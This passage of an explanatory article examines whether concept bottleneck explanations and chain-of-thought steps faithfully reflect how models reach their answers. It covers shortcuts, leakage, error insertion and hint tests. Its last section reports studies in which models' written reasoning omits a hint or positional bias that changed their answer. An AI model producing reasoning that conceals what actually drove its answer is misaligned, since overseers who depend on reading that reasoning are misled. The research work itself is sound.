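A reader can take the bird models' displayed concepts to mean that the encoder computed each value from the feature the concept names, and that the head computed the answer from those values alone.

### Accurate concepts and sufficient concepts

Some researchers use "faithful" to mean something closer to concept accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues call the step that computes the concept scores faithful if it minimizes the expected mismatch with the true concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, but requires that a faithful CBM detect the concepts properly and that its concept representations contain only the intended meaning.

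The second condition fits the two-part claim, but the first requires more. Suppose the encoder examines a striped chest, misses the stripes and passes "not striped" to the head, which then predicts the wrong species. The displayed concept is wrong about the bird, though it accurately shows what the head received. That is enough for a user who wants to know why the model failed, but a user who wants to learn about the bird also needs the concept to be correct.

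Whether a concept counts as correctly detected also depends on where the "true" values come from. For a collection of news articles with images, Moreau and colleagues had the language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet propose the concepts and took the true values from two other models' similarity scores. High concept accuracy on this data therefore means agreement with those two models. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* that labels from such models can differ considerably from experts' labels.

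Concepts can also contain enough information to determine the answer even when the model didn't use them. For example, CUB's 112 true concepts identify almost every species, but a hybrid CBM could predict the species from its unnamed units instead. Turan and colleagues call their system's explanations faithful when, under certain conditions, a few selected concepts carry nearly all the information about the class, but they state that this is not a causal guarantee. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) similarly distinguishes information present in a representation from information the model uses.

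### Four causes of the same wrong answer

A photograph shows a bird of species A. The model displays "striped chest: yes" and "crested head: no". Both values match the labels, but the model predicts species B. At least four causes could produce this result, and only one clearly makes the explanation unfaithful.

The concept list may be incomplete. In the invented set of 100 photographs used earlier to define completeness, 20 birds had a striped chest and no crest. Twelve were species B and eight were species A. The best possible head predicts B for all 20, and this bird is one of the eight. If the encoder correctly detected the striped chest and the lack of a crest, the explanation is faithful, but it doesn't fully justify the answer because those two values make B only 60% likely.

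The head may have a bad rule. Suppose B is the only species with both stripes and a crest, so the two concepts determine the answer. The head computes 4 × stripes + 4 × crest − 3 and predicts B if the total is positive, so either feature alone is enough for it to predict B. This bird has stripes but no crest, so its total is 4 + 0 − 3 = 1 and the head wrongly predicts B. The explanation is again faithful, and it helps locate the fault because an expert can see that the reasons don't support the answer.

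Lending laws similarly separate faithfulness from justification. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A lender could meet that requirement and still have made a bad decision.

The head may rely on leaked information. Suppose the species are the same as in the last case, but the head subtracts 5 instead of 3, which gives the right answer for every combination of true values. Birds of species B usually sit on grass, and the encoder has learned to raise the crest score when it detects grass. This bird has no crest but is on grass, so its crest score is 0.4, which correctly rounds to "no". The total is 4 + 1.6 − 5 = 0.6, so the model predicts B. With the displayed values, the total would be −1 and the model would predict A, the right species. The explanation is unfaithful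 because it omits the effect of the grass, which caused the error. Displaying 0.4 instead of "no" would make it somewhat more faithful, but users still wouldn't know that the score came from the grass.

The concept labels may be wrong. Suppose B has a striped chest and A a plain one, and the head uses this rule. The chest in the photograph is plain, but the annotator mistook a shadow for stripes. The encoder also predicts stripes, so its concept prediction counts as correct, and the head predicts B. The labels can't show whether the explanation is faithful. If the shadow also caused the encoder's prediction, the display accurately shows the encoder's error. If the encoder inferred the stripes from the grass, "striped chest" is the wrong name for what led to the answer.

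*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) reports misleading labels in BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes labeled with 21 yes-or-no concepts. In many scenes where a left turn was a correct action, the labels marked the concepts needed for it as absent. Models trained on these labels learned to predict "absent" too. These predictions matched the labels, but they led the traffic rules in the models' last stage to rule out the left turn.

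### Right answers from wrong concepts

Correct concepts and a correct answer don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. In the earlier example with reeds and grass, the model got every concept and every species right under training conditions, even though it told the species apart by their backgrounds.

In neuro-symbolic models, an encoder usually learns to predict concepts, and a fixed logical rule written by the developers turns them into an answer. Training often uses the right answers but no concept labels. Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a way of predicting concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

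*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A model that confuses the two concepts still stops whenever it should. If there is a pedestrian but no red light, the model correctly stops, but its explanation is a red light that isn't there. If both are present, the displayed concepts and the answer are all correct even though the model has taken each object for the other, so checking only that scene would not reveal the mistake. The mistake would become dangerous if developers reused the encoder in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance could drive towards a pedestrian after mistaking them for a red light.

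Shortcuts can be numerous even in tiny problems. Suppose a model learns to read handwritten digits from just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Let g be the true concepts of a training example, α(g) the concepts that the model reports and β the fixed rule. The number of shortcuts is

Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every training example] − 1,

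where the sum runs over all the mappings the model could learn and the final 1 removes the correct one. If the model reads each digit separately as any number from 0 to 9, it has ten ways to make 9 and six ways to make 5. That gives 60 mappings, of which 59 are shortcuts. Some only swap two digits, and *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind. Adding the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data leaves only the correct mapping.

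More data doesn't always prevent shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of model to tell whether the number of ones among three bits was odd, using all eight combinations. All 30 of the nearly optimal models they collected of each kind had learned a shortcut. None learned one when the models had to handle each concept separately. This restriction wasn't enough when models learned to add digits from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Two of the three kinds had F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false detections, above 98 out of 100 on the sums but below 1 on the digits.

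Concept bottleneck models have even more freedom, because they also learn the head. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, studied models that predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd or even. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model learns it. In tests with all ten digits and no concept labels, six kinds of model had F1 scores of 90 to 99 for the answer, but none exceeded 49 for the digits.

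They then trained a CBM on every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one, which they kept for a separate test. They also trained some versions on concept labels, or on examples that taught the head the right answers for true concepts. The table gives F1 scores.

| Extra training | Answers, familiar kinds of pair | Answers, new kind of pair | Head given true digits, new kind of pair |
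|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1 | 47 |
| Head examples | 99 | 1 | 58 |
| Concept labels | 97 | 40 | 31 |
| Both | 97 | 97 | 69 |

A model without extra training can succeed on the familiar pairs by coding odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtracting the second code from the first. The result is 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, and 0 for two odd or two even digits. For the new kind of pair, an even digit followed by an odd one, the result is −1, which did not occur in the model's training.

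The row for concept labels shows a real case like the bad rule in the bird example. The head did badly on the new kind of pair even when it was given the true digits. The encoder probably read most of the digits correctly, since the individual digits were familiar. If so, a display of two correct digits beside the wrong answer could be faithful.

### Tests to find the cause

Researchers can narrow down the cause of a wrong answer with four tests. The order matters because ruling out some causes with the earlier tests makes the later ones easier to interpret.

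The quickest test is to give the head the true concept values. If the head is then accurate across the whole test set, neither an incomplete concept list nor a bad rule can explain most of the errors. The CUB heads that Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained pass this test. The test has to use the kind of input on which the errors occur. When given the true digits, the head that Bortolotti and colleagues trained with concept labels scored 88 on familiar kinds of pair but 31 on the new kind.

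If the displayed concepts for a single photograph were already right and its answer changes from wrong to right, something beyond those concepts caused the error. If the answer stays wrong, the concept list, the rule or the labels may be the cause. Leakage may also have contributed, since leaked information can push the answer towards the same wrong species as a bad rule would.

Researchers can next compare the model with the best predictor they can train on true concepts. If this predictor clearly beats the model's own head, that suggests a bad rule. If both do poorly, that suggests an incomplete list or unreliable labels. If the complete model, using its own scores, beats a predictor that is close to the best possible, it must be using additional information. Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as this extra accuracy, except in models with a side channel, which can legitimately exceed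 the predictor's accuracy.

A surplus of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because detection errors can cancel the gain, and no surplus is possible when the concept list is complete. Debole and colleagues use a more sensitive comparison. They order the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer, then train one pair of linear classifiers on the first concept, another pair on the first two, and so on. One classifier in each pair receives true values and the other receives predicted ones. The least correlated concepts should be almost useless, so a classifier that does well with their predicted values must be using leaked information.

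For a single photograph, researchers can check what the best predictor outputs for the same concept values. If it also predicts species B, those values don't identify species A. If it predicts A, the values do identify the species, and the head should have used them better. This check is less certain with a long concept list, where many combinations of values occur only once.

Rounding the scores shows whether the decimals matter. Researchers should measure both accuracy and the number of changed answers, because corrections and new mistakes can cancel out. Any changed answer must have depended on something that the yes-or-no display left out. If no answers change, the decimals didn't decide them, but the head could still be using a side channel, or the encoder could be inferring whole concepts from the background. In an ordinary CBM, if a photograph's displayed concepts are all correct,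 rounding its scores only repeats the first test, because the rounded values are the true values. Rounding is more informative across a test set, where some concepts are wrong.

The last test changes the hidden information while keeping the displayed concepts the same. Researchers can edit the background, or replace the model's scores, vectors or side-channel values with those from another photograph that has the same displayed concepts. Values from real photographs are better than blanks because unusual inputs can distort the result. The share of answers that change across a test set measures how often hidden information matters. A changed answer for a single photograph shows that the displayed concepts alone didn't determine the original answer. An unchanged answer rules out only the hidden information they changed.

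This test can show that the model uses the hidden information, whereas training a classifier to detect the background from the scores shows only that the scores contain it. The test also concerns the original answer more directly than an intervention curve does.

The table shows the species that each test would give for the striped bird without a crest. The bird's true species is A, and the model originally answered B.

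| Cause | Head given labelled values | Best predictor from labelled values | Rounded scores | Grass removed, same displayed concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete list | B | B | B | B |
| Bad rule in the head | B | A | B | B |
| Leaked information | A | A | A | A |
| Wrong label | B | B | B | B |

All four tests keep the recorded concept values, so they give the same results for an incomplete list and a wrong label. Someone has to look at the photograph again to tell these two causes apart. If the chest is plain, entering "not striped" changes the head's answer to A, which confirms that the label and the encoder were both wrong. Researchers can then remove the grass from the photograph. If the encoder no longer detects stripes, the grass was probably the source of the "striped chest" value and the explanation was unfaithful. If the stripes disappear only when they remove the shadow,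 the encoder misread the chest and the explanation was faithful.

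## Correct reasoning steps followed by a wrong answer

Unlike the head of a basic concept bottleneck model, a language model still has the question in view when it answers, so even a perfect chain of thought leaves a side channel open. *CausalFlip* (2026) gives the usual formula. If x is the question and z₁, z₂ and so on are the tokens (words or parts of words) of the reasoning and then the answer, the probability of the whole output is

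p(z|x) = Π p(z_t | x, z₁, …, z_{t−1}).

The question x appears in every factor, including those for the answer.

The side channel can lead a model to a wrong answer even when its reasoning steps are correct. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It correctly works out that the third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. But if the question contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy 32 into its last line. The side channel can also help. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step of a small model's reasoning, and the model still usually solved easy maths problems.

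A reasoning chain has no fixed list of steps, so it can also leave out one that the answer needs. The model uses the earlier steps as input when it writes each new one, so one early mistake can make several later steps wrong.

### Step accuracy, whole-chain correctness and answer accuracy

Suppose a model attempts N problems and its reasoning chain for problem j has T_j steps. Let v_tj be 1 if step t of that chain is right and 0 otherwise, and let a_j be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

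- Step accuracy = Σ_j Σ_t v_tj / Σ_j T_j
- Whole-chain correctness = (1/N) Σ_j 1[v_tj = 1 for every t]
- Final-answer accuracy = (1/N) Σ_j a_j

These measures correspond to concept accuracy, the all-correct rate and task accuracy, but step accuracy is less well defined than concept accuracy because it depends on how the text is divided into steps. A chain with one wrong step out of three has a step accuracy of 67%. Dividing the same text into six steps, with one still wrong, raises it to 83%.

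Graders also have to decide how to treat a step that builds on an earlier mistake. If a chain contains "36 − 8 = 26" and then "26 / 2 = 13", the second calculation is valid, but its result is wrong for the problem. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, count a step as valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. They judge separately whether the chain as a whole is a valid derivation. Combining that judgment with whether the answer is correct gives four possible outcomes.

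A wrong answer is weak evidence that the steps before it were wrong. *Shape of Thought* (2025) points out that reasoning chains with wrong answers can still contain many correct steps.

### True steps and a wrong answer

A teacher buys 3 boxes of 12 pens, gives away 8 and finds that half of the rest are dry. How many working pens are left? The right answer is 14, but both of these chains end with 28.

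| | Chain with an omitted step | Chain with a wrong final line |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3 × 12 = 36 | 3 × 12 = 36 |
| Step 2 | 36 − 8 = 28 | 36 − 8 = 28 |
| Step 3 | (missing) | 28 / 2 = 14 |
| Answer | 28 | 28 |

Every written step is true, so both chains have a step accuracy of 100%. The first resembles a model with an incomplete concept list, because its two steps leave out that half of the pens are dry. The second resembles a model with a bad head, because its steps contain the right answer but its final line gives a different one. A reader can catch the second error by comparing the answer with the last step, but has to go back to the question to catch the first.

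Omissions also happen in real reasoning chains. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes a model that states two relevant conditions and later leaves out the second.

The formula for whole-chain correctness counts both chains as correct. Under Shukla and colleagues' definition, only the second is correct, because the first doesn't validly derive the number of working pens. The measured rate of correct chains with wrong answers therefore depends on the grading rule.

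A model can also find the right solution and then abandon it. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) calls this error "overthinking" and uses GPT-5 as the judge. The reasoning chain in such a case contains the right answer, but later steps may be wrong.

### Measured combinations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an early count of all four combinations. The table shows the percentage of problems in each combination for four of the paper's six tasks. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, and ProofWriter tests logical deduction.

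| Task | Model | Both right | Only chain right | Only answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | GPT-3.5 | 44.6 | 44.0 | 0.4 | 11.0 |
| Three-digit multiplication | GPT-4 | 80.4 | 16.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Six-digit addition | GPT-3.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 64.8 | 32.6 |
| Six-digit addition | GPT-4 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 0.2 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 |
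| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 94.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| ProofWriter | GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 46.0 |
| ProofWriter | GPT-4 | 64.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 30.0 |

For the arithmetic tasks, GPT-3.5 turned the written steps into equations, which the researchers compared with the correct ones. For the other tasks, two of the researchers read 200 chains per task. They agreed on 96% of the 100 chains they both checked.

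In multiplication, about 90% of GPT-4's wrong answers followed a correct chain. For 858 × 624, it correctly wrote the partial products 3,432, 17,160 and 514,800, then gave their sum as 533,392 instead of 535,392. Bao and colleagues counted the partial products as the chain and the sum as the answer. If they had counted the addition as a step, this chain would have been wrong, so the high rate partly reflects how they separated the chain from the answer.

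The zeros for GSM8K and ProofWriter also depend on the grading. The judges marked a chain incorrect if it failed to deduce the correct answer, so they would probably have rejected at least the pen example's chain with the missing step. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that true steps reliably lead to right answers.

The mismatch is reversed on addition problems. GPT-4 got almost every sum right, but about three quarters of its answers came after an incorrect chain of reasoning. It hardly needed to write out the steps, because it was right 99.6% of the time without them. Writing out the steps lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 96.2% to 67.4%.

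The form of the question also affects how often wrong reasoning ends in a right answer, since a guess on a true-or-false question has a 50% chance of being right. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted* (2025) examined outputs with a mistake in the reasoning, the choice or both. On one set of true-or-false questions, about 96% of these outputs from the model Gemma had the right choice but wrong reasoning.

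### Seven correct steps and the wrong final word

A newer test makes it clearer what counts as a step. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, gave models the truth table of a logical operator, sometimes under an invented name. "TARN", for example, is true only if both inputs are false. The models then had to apply the operator several times, using each result as an input to the next step. The last result is the answer, so the final line only has to repeat it.

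Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, got 31 of 450 seven-step problems wrong (6.9%). In all 31 cases, every written step was right and the last one gave "True", but the model's final answer was "False". In a second run of 300 problems, a program checked the reasoning chains behind all 34 errors and found the same pattern. The pattern also held for 17 of 19 errors in chains that mixed operators rather than repeating one.

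Rao and colleagues then showed the 31 chains to models in new conversations and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude answered correctly for all 31 and GPT-4o for 30, so the chains were clear enough to read. When a new prompt made Claude fill in a template with one table lookup per step, errors fell from 34 in 300 problems to none.

The cause remains unclear. Rao and colleagues suggest that Claude stops extracting the answer reliably at about seven steps, but it made only five errors in 450 problems with eight steps. The standard prompt also told models to answer with only "True" or "False", but Claude wrote its reasoning anyway. This conflict may have contributed to the wrong answers.

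Not all models of the period failed this way. GPT-4o solved all 450 seven-step problems, as did o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, got 35 wrong, but the study doesn't report whether those errors arose in the steps or the final line.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports four combinations, for 1,183 chains from four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two experts used signs in the text to judge whether each chain reflected the model's actual reasoning.

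| | Faithful chain | Unfaithful chain |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts considered the chain faithful for 48% of the wrong answers. A chain that openly contains a mistake can still be faithful, so this figure doesn't measure how often correct steps come with a wrong answer. The experts also treated skipped steps as a sign of unfaithfulness, so they might have put the first pen chain in the right-hand column even though each of its steps is true.

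### The compositionality gap

A model can also know the parts of an answer without being able to combine them. Suppose it correctly answers "In which country was the runner Eliud Kipchoge born?" (Kenya) and, separately, "What is the capital of Kenya?" (Nairobi). It may still fail when someone asks for the capital of the country where Kipchoge was born. Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022 and defined it as

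1 − P(combined question right | all sub-questions right).

If a model gets both sub-questions right for 80 combined questions but answers only 48 of the combined questions correctly, the gap is 1 − 48/80, or 40%. Press and colleagues found a gap of about 40% in the GPT-3 models, and it didn't shrink as the models got larger.

The sub-questions are asked in separate conversations, so the model can't see its answers to them when it answers the combined question. In a chain of thought, it can see its earlier steps, which can make a large difference, as in the logic problems of Rao and colleagues. GPT-4o got every one-step problem right, but its accuracy on two-step TARN problems was only 36%, worse than guessing. Its answers to these problems averaged five tokens, too few to write out both steps. In another run, its accuracy on two-step TARN problems rose from 33% to 100% when the prompt asked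 for step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning model o3-mini solved all the two-step problems under the standard prompt.

By 2025, written reasoning was enough to close the gap on simple logic problems. This evidence doesn't directly apply to the questions Press and colleagues studied, because Rao and colleagues supplied the truth tables, whereas a question about Kipchoge requires the model to recall facts.

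### Right rationales and wrong actions

When a language model acts as an agent, the final line of its output is an action. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a game with several buttons, each with an unknown average reward. The agent has 50 turns and has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others. A standard algorithm, UCB, gives each button a value equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons with fewer tries, then presses the button with the highest value.

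The researchers told the model Gemma 2 27B to write out the algorithm, compute the values and act on them. They counted a rationale as correct if it gave the highest value to the same button as the real algorithm did. By this measure, 87% of the rationales were correct. Yet even after a correct rationale, the model chose the best button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the "greedy" choice, the button with the highest value among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%, which leads to the same conclusion.)

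A greedy choice can differ from the best one only if the best button is still untried. Most of the mismatch therefore comes from a failure to try new buttons, which is a narrower problem than a general inability to act on a correct rationale. This reading is supported by Gemma 2 27B performing almost as well as the algorithm when the agent had to try every button once at the start.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up on a newer model, gpt-oss-20b. The agent moves through a small grid, where it has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The researchers used the model's internal activations to estimate where it "believed" it was, and its choices to estimate how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move under that belief minus the expected value of the move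 the agent made.

The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the agent to act before reasoning, and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning seems to have brought the agent's actions closer to its beliefs without fully aligning them. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the estimated values correctly predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

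Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases that don't depend on these estimates. In each, the agent walked into a wall even though it had correctly reported that the way was blocked in a separate query about the same position. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens.

### Grading steps or answers in training

Developers can reward a model for correct answers, correct steps or both. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and the steps earn a score equal to the fraction that are correct. The last column weights the step score by 0.9 and the answer score by 0.1.

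| Output | Answer only | Steps only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps right, answer right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Steps right, answer wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Steps wrong, answer right | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Steps wrong, answer wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

Grading only the final answer penalises a wrong answer after correct steps, but it also rewards a lucky answer after wrong ones. Grading only the steps penalises the wrong steps but not the wrong answer. It may still improve answers indirectly, since correct steps usually help, but it does not directly train the model to copy the last result correctly. The pen chain with the missing step would also get full marks unless the grader checks for omissions.

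The effect of a mixed reward depends on the model's other outputs for the same question. In a common training method called GRPO, the model produces a group of outputs for each question, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains one output of each kind in the table, the mixed rewards average 0.5, and the output with right steps and a wrong answer has an advantage of about +0.88, so training would make it more likely. If all the outputs have correct steps and half have the right answer, the rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, and the outputs with wrong answers have an advantage of −1. The mixed reward therefore strongly discourages wrong answers only once the model's steps are mostly right.

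In a direct comparison on GSM8K with small models, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found valid chains for 22% of 45 sampled questions after step-only training, and for 60% after training on a mixture with the same 0.9 and 0.1 weights. The models with step-only training often wrote overlong chains whose steps looked plausible individually but contradicted each other. Those with answer-only training made more mistakes in derivations and arithmetic. The sample is small, but a difference of about 17 chains out of 45 is unlikely to be due to chance. These percentages measure how often chains were valid, not how often a valid chain ended in a wrong answer.

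Step grading is also expensive if people have to label the steps, and an automatic judge can be biased. Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, avoid step labels by supplementing the answer reward with a score based on the model's internal uncertainty. The score falls if, for example, the uncertainty swings up and down during the chain. They report better accuracy than with answer-only training or step supervision. But the score doesn't measure whether any step is true, so a model could get a good score for a confident, steady chain that contains a false step.

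For agents, answer-level grading rewards the action. Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 on their own written rationales, with rewards from the button game. After training, both versions came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button, and the 2B model tried more of the buttons. Adding an extra point for each untried button pressed raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues conclude that this training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. Most of the 27B model's mismatches involved untried buttons, so wider exploration is a plausible way to narrow the gap. However, counting correct rationales followed by wrong actions before and after training would give more direct evidence than measuring exploration.

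## Whether the written steps produce the answer

In one chain from the pen example, the model correctly calculates 36, 28 and 14 but then answers 28. It may have copied 28 from its second step, or it may have reached 28 without using the written steps, in which case the steps are true but don't explain the mistake. The text would be the same either way, so researchers change a step or the question and see whether the answer changes, or they examine the model's internal activations.

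### Cutting the chain short

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues stopped models' chains of thought partway and asked for the answer. They measured how often this answer matched the one the model gave after completing all the steps. If the answers match even when the chain is stopped before the first step, the model reaches the same answer without writing any steps.

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because a model can often reach the same answer in several ways. Barez and colleagues describe a test by Lanham's group in which the model still answered that √144 is 12 after the researchers deleted "144 = 12 × 12" from its chain of thought. The model could have remembered the fact from training, but it may still have used the written step when it was available. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because a chain that breaks off in the middle is unlike the model's normal writing, and that alone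 could change the answer.

Some steps seem to have no effect on the answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, removed every step that didn't lead to the answer and had the models answer again. In eight of ten combinations of model and dataset, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point, although gains and losses may have cancelled out.

### Inserting an error

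A stronger test is to make a step false and see whether the answer changes to match. Suppose a model has solved the pen problem correctly, and a researcher changes "36 − 8 = 28" to "36 − 8 = 30", deletes the later steps and has the model continue. If it answers 15, it has used the false step. If it answers 14, it may not have used the written step, or it may have corrected the error.

Jia and Mu ran this test on three small models, using problems from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). They used only problems that the model had first solved correctly in several steps. The table shows how often the models followed the error, with their normal accuracy in brackets.

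| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed more errors on the tasks they found harder. Jia and Mu conclude that written steps are "decorative" on easy tasks and become "load-bearing" as a task approaches the limit of a model's ability. The DeepSeek model, which was trained in extended reasoning, followed far fewer errors, and the number didn't rise steadily with difficulty.

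The first comparison had a flaw, because only the GSM8K errors were wrong numbers or operations. The errors in the other two sets were verbal, such as a confident assertion of the wrong option. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations on Gemma:

| Type of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic from BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types had more effect on the harder arithmetic. Within MMLU, where the format stays the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for questions about global facts. In a regression on all 28,584 of Gemma's continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the regression explained. But the regression can't fully separate difficulty from subject and format, because "difficulty" was a ranking of four groups of tasks that also differ in both.

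The study's labels are another weakness. Two people reread a random sample of continuations and found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% under the study's labels. But their figures were 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the three datasets stayed in the same order.

The test is good evidence of how a model handles a false step that someone else has put into its chain. This matters in practice because a model may receive false information from a search tool or another model. The test is weaker evidence about the model's own reasoning. A model that accepts "the answer is clearly B" may just be suggestible, especially on a question of fact where it was already unsure.

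When a model resists the error, it is also difficult to tell whether it silently bypassed the error or openly corrected it. Jia and Mu used another language model to judge this, and it classified between 4% and 89% of the resisted errors as silent bypasses, depending on its instructions. The share of followed errors is much more reliable because it depends mainly on whether the final answer is wrong.

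### Where in the chain the influence weakens

In Jia and Mu's tests on Gemma, early errors had the most influence. The model followed 33.5% of the errors placed a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4% of those in the middle and 22.5% of those three quarters of the way through. This is partly because more steps can build on an early error.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the point after which steps stop mattering. They measured confidence as the margin between the model's internal score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one. They then corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and measured the margin again:

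loss of confidence = (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin| × 100.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. A negative value means the model became more confident in the right answer after the corruption. The researchers tested 100 problems per task. PrOntoQA consists of deductions with invented words, such as "every wumpus is a zumpus".

| Model | Accuracy on PrOntoQA | Loss of confidence on PrOntoQA | Loss of confidence on GSM8K |
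|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 20.6% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 100% | 84.3% | 96.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | −52.5% | 61.5% |

Three models with almost the same accuracy on PrOntoQA therefore depended on their steps to very different degrees. Ye and colleagues think that Gemma had already worked out the answer and that its written steps interfered.

The GSM8K column seems to contradict Jia and Mu, who found that Gemma followed only 3.9% of the errors on the same kind of problem, but the tests differed. Jia and Mu let the model keep writing after the error, so it had a chance to recover. Ye and colleagues measured its confidence right after the corrupted step, with the rest of the chain missing. A model can lose 61.5% of its margin without changing its answer, and some of the loss may come from the missing steps instead of the false one. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that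 a small loss may only mean that the earlier steps were already enough.

They call the step with the largest effect the "reasoning horizon" and place it 70–85% of the way through the chain. Their own figures fit this range poorly:

| Task | Steps in the chain | Llama | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
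| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine values lie between 70% and 85%. For two models on PrOntoQA, the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps where influence could weaken. The results are better evidence that steps differ in influence than that every chain ends with unnecessary steps.

### Adding a hint

Changing the question can reveal that something other than the written steps influenced the answer. Suppose a model answers the pen problem correctly, and a researcher then adds "a colleague thinks the answer is 28" to the question. If the model now writes the same three correct steps but answers 28, the hint caused the mistake. If the written steps don't mention the hint, they omit the cause of the wrong answer.

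In a 2023 version of this test, summarised by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues put the right option in the same position in every multiple-choice example. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position in new questions, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written steps contained detailed reasons for the wrong options but no mention of the pattern.

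Chen and colleagues (2025) put a suggested answer into the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Another comparison found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable reasoning training, 7%. The rates for R1 differ because they depend on the hints and questions, so neither is a general measure of how often the model discloses what influenced its answers.

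The test works best when the researcher knows that the hint changed the answer, because if the model would have answered 28 anyway, there was no influence to mention. Barez and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that counting mentions can overstate unfaithfulness. A high rate of mentions doesn't show that every written step contributed to the answer, since a chain can acknowledge the hint and still include steps that played no part.

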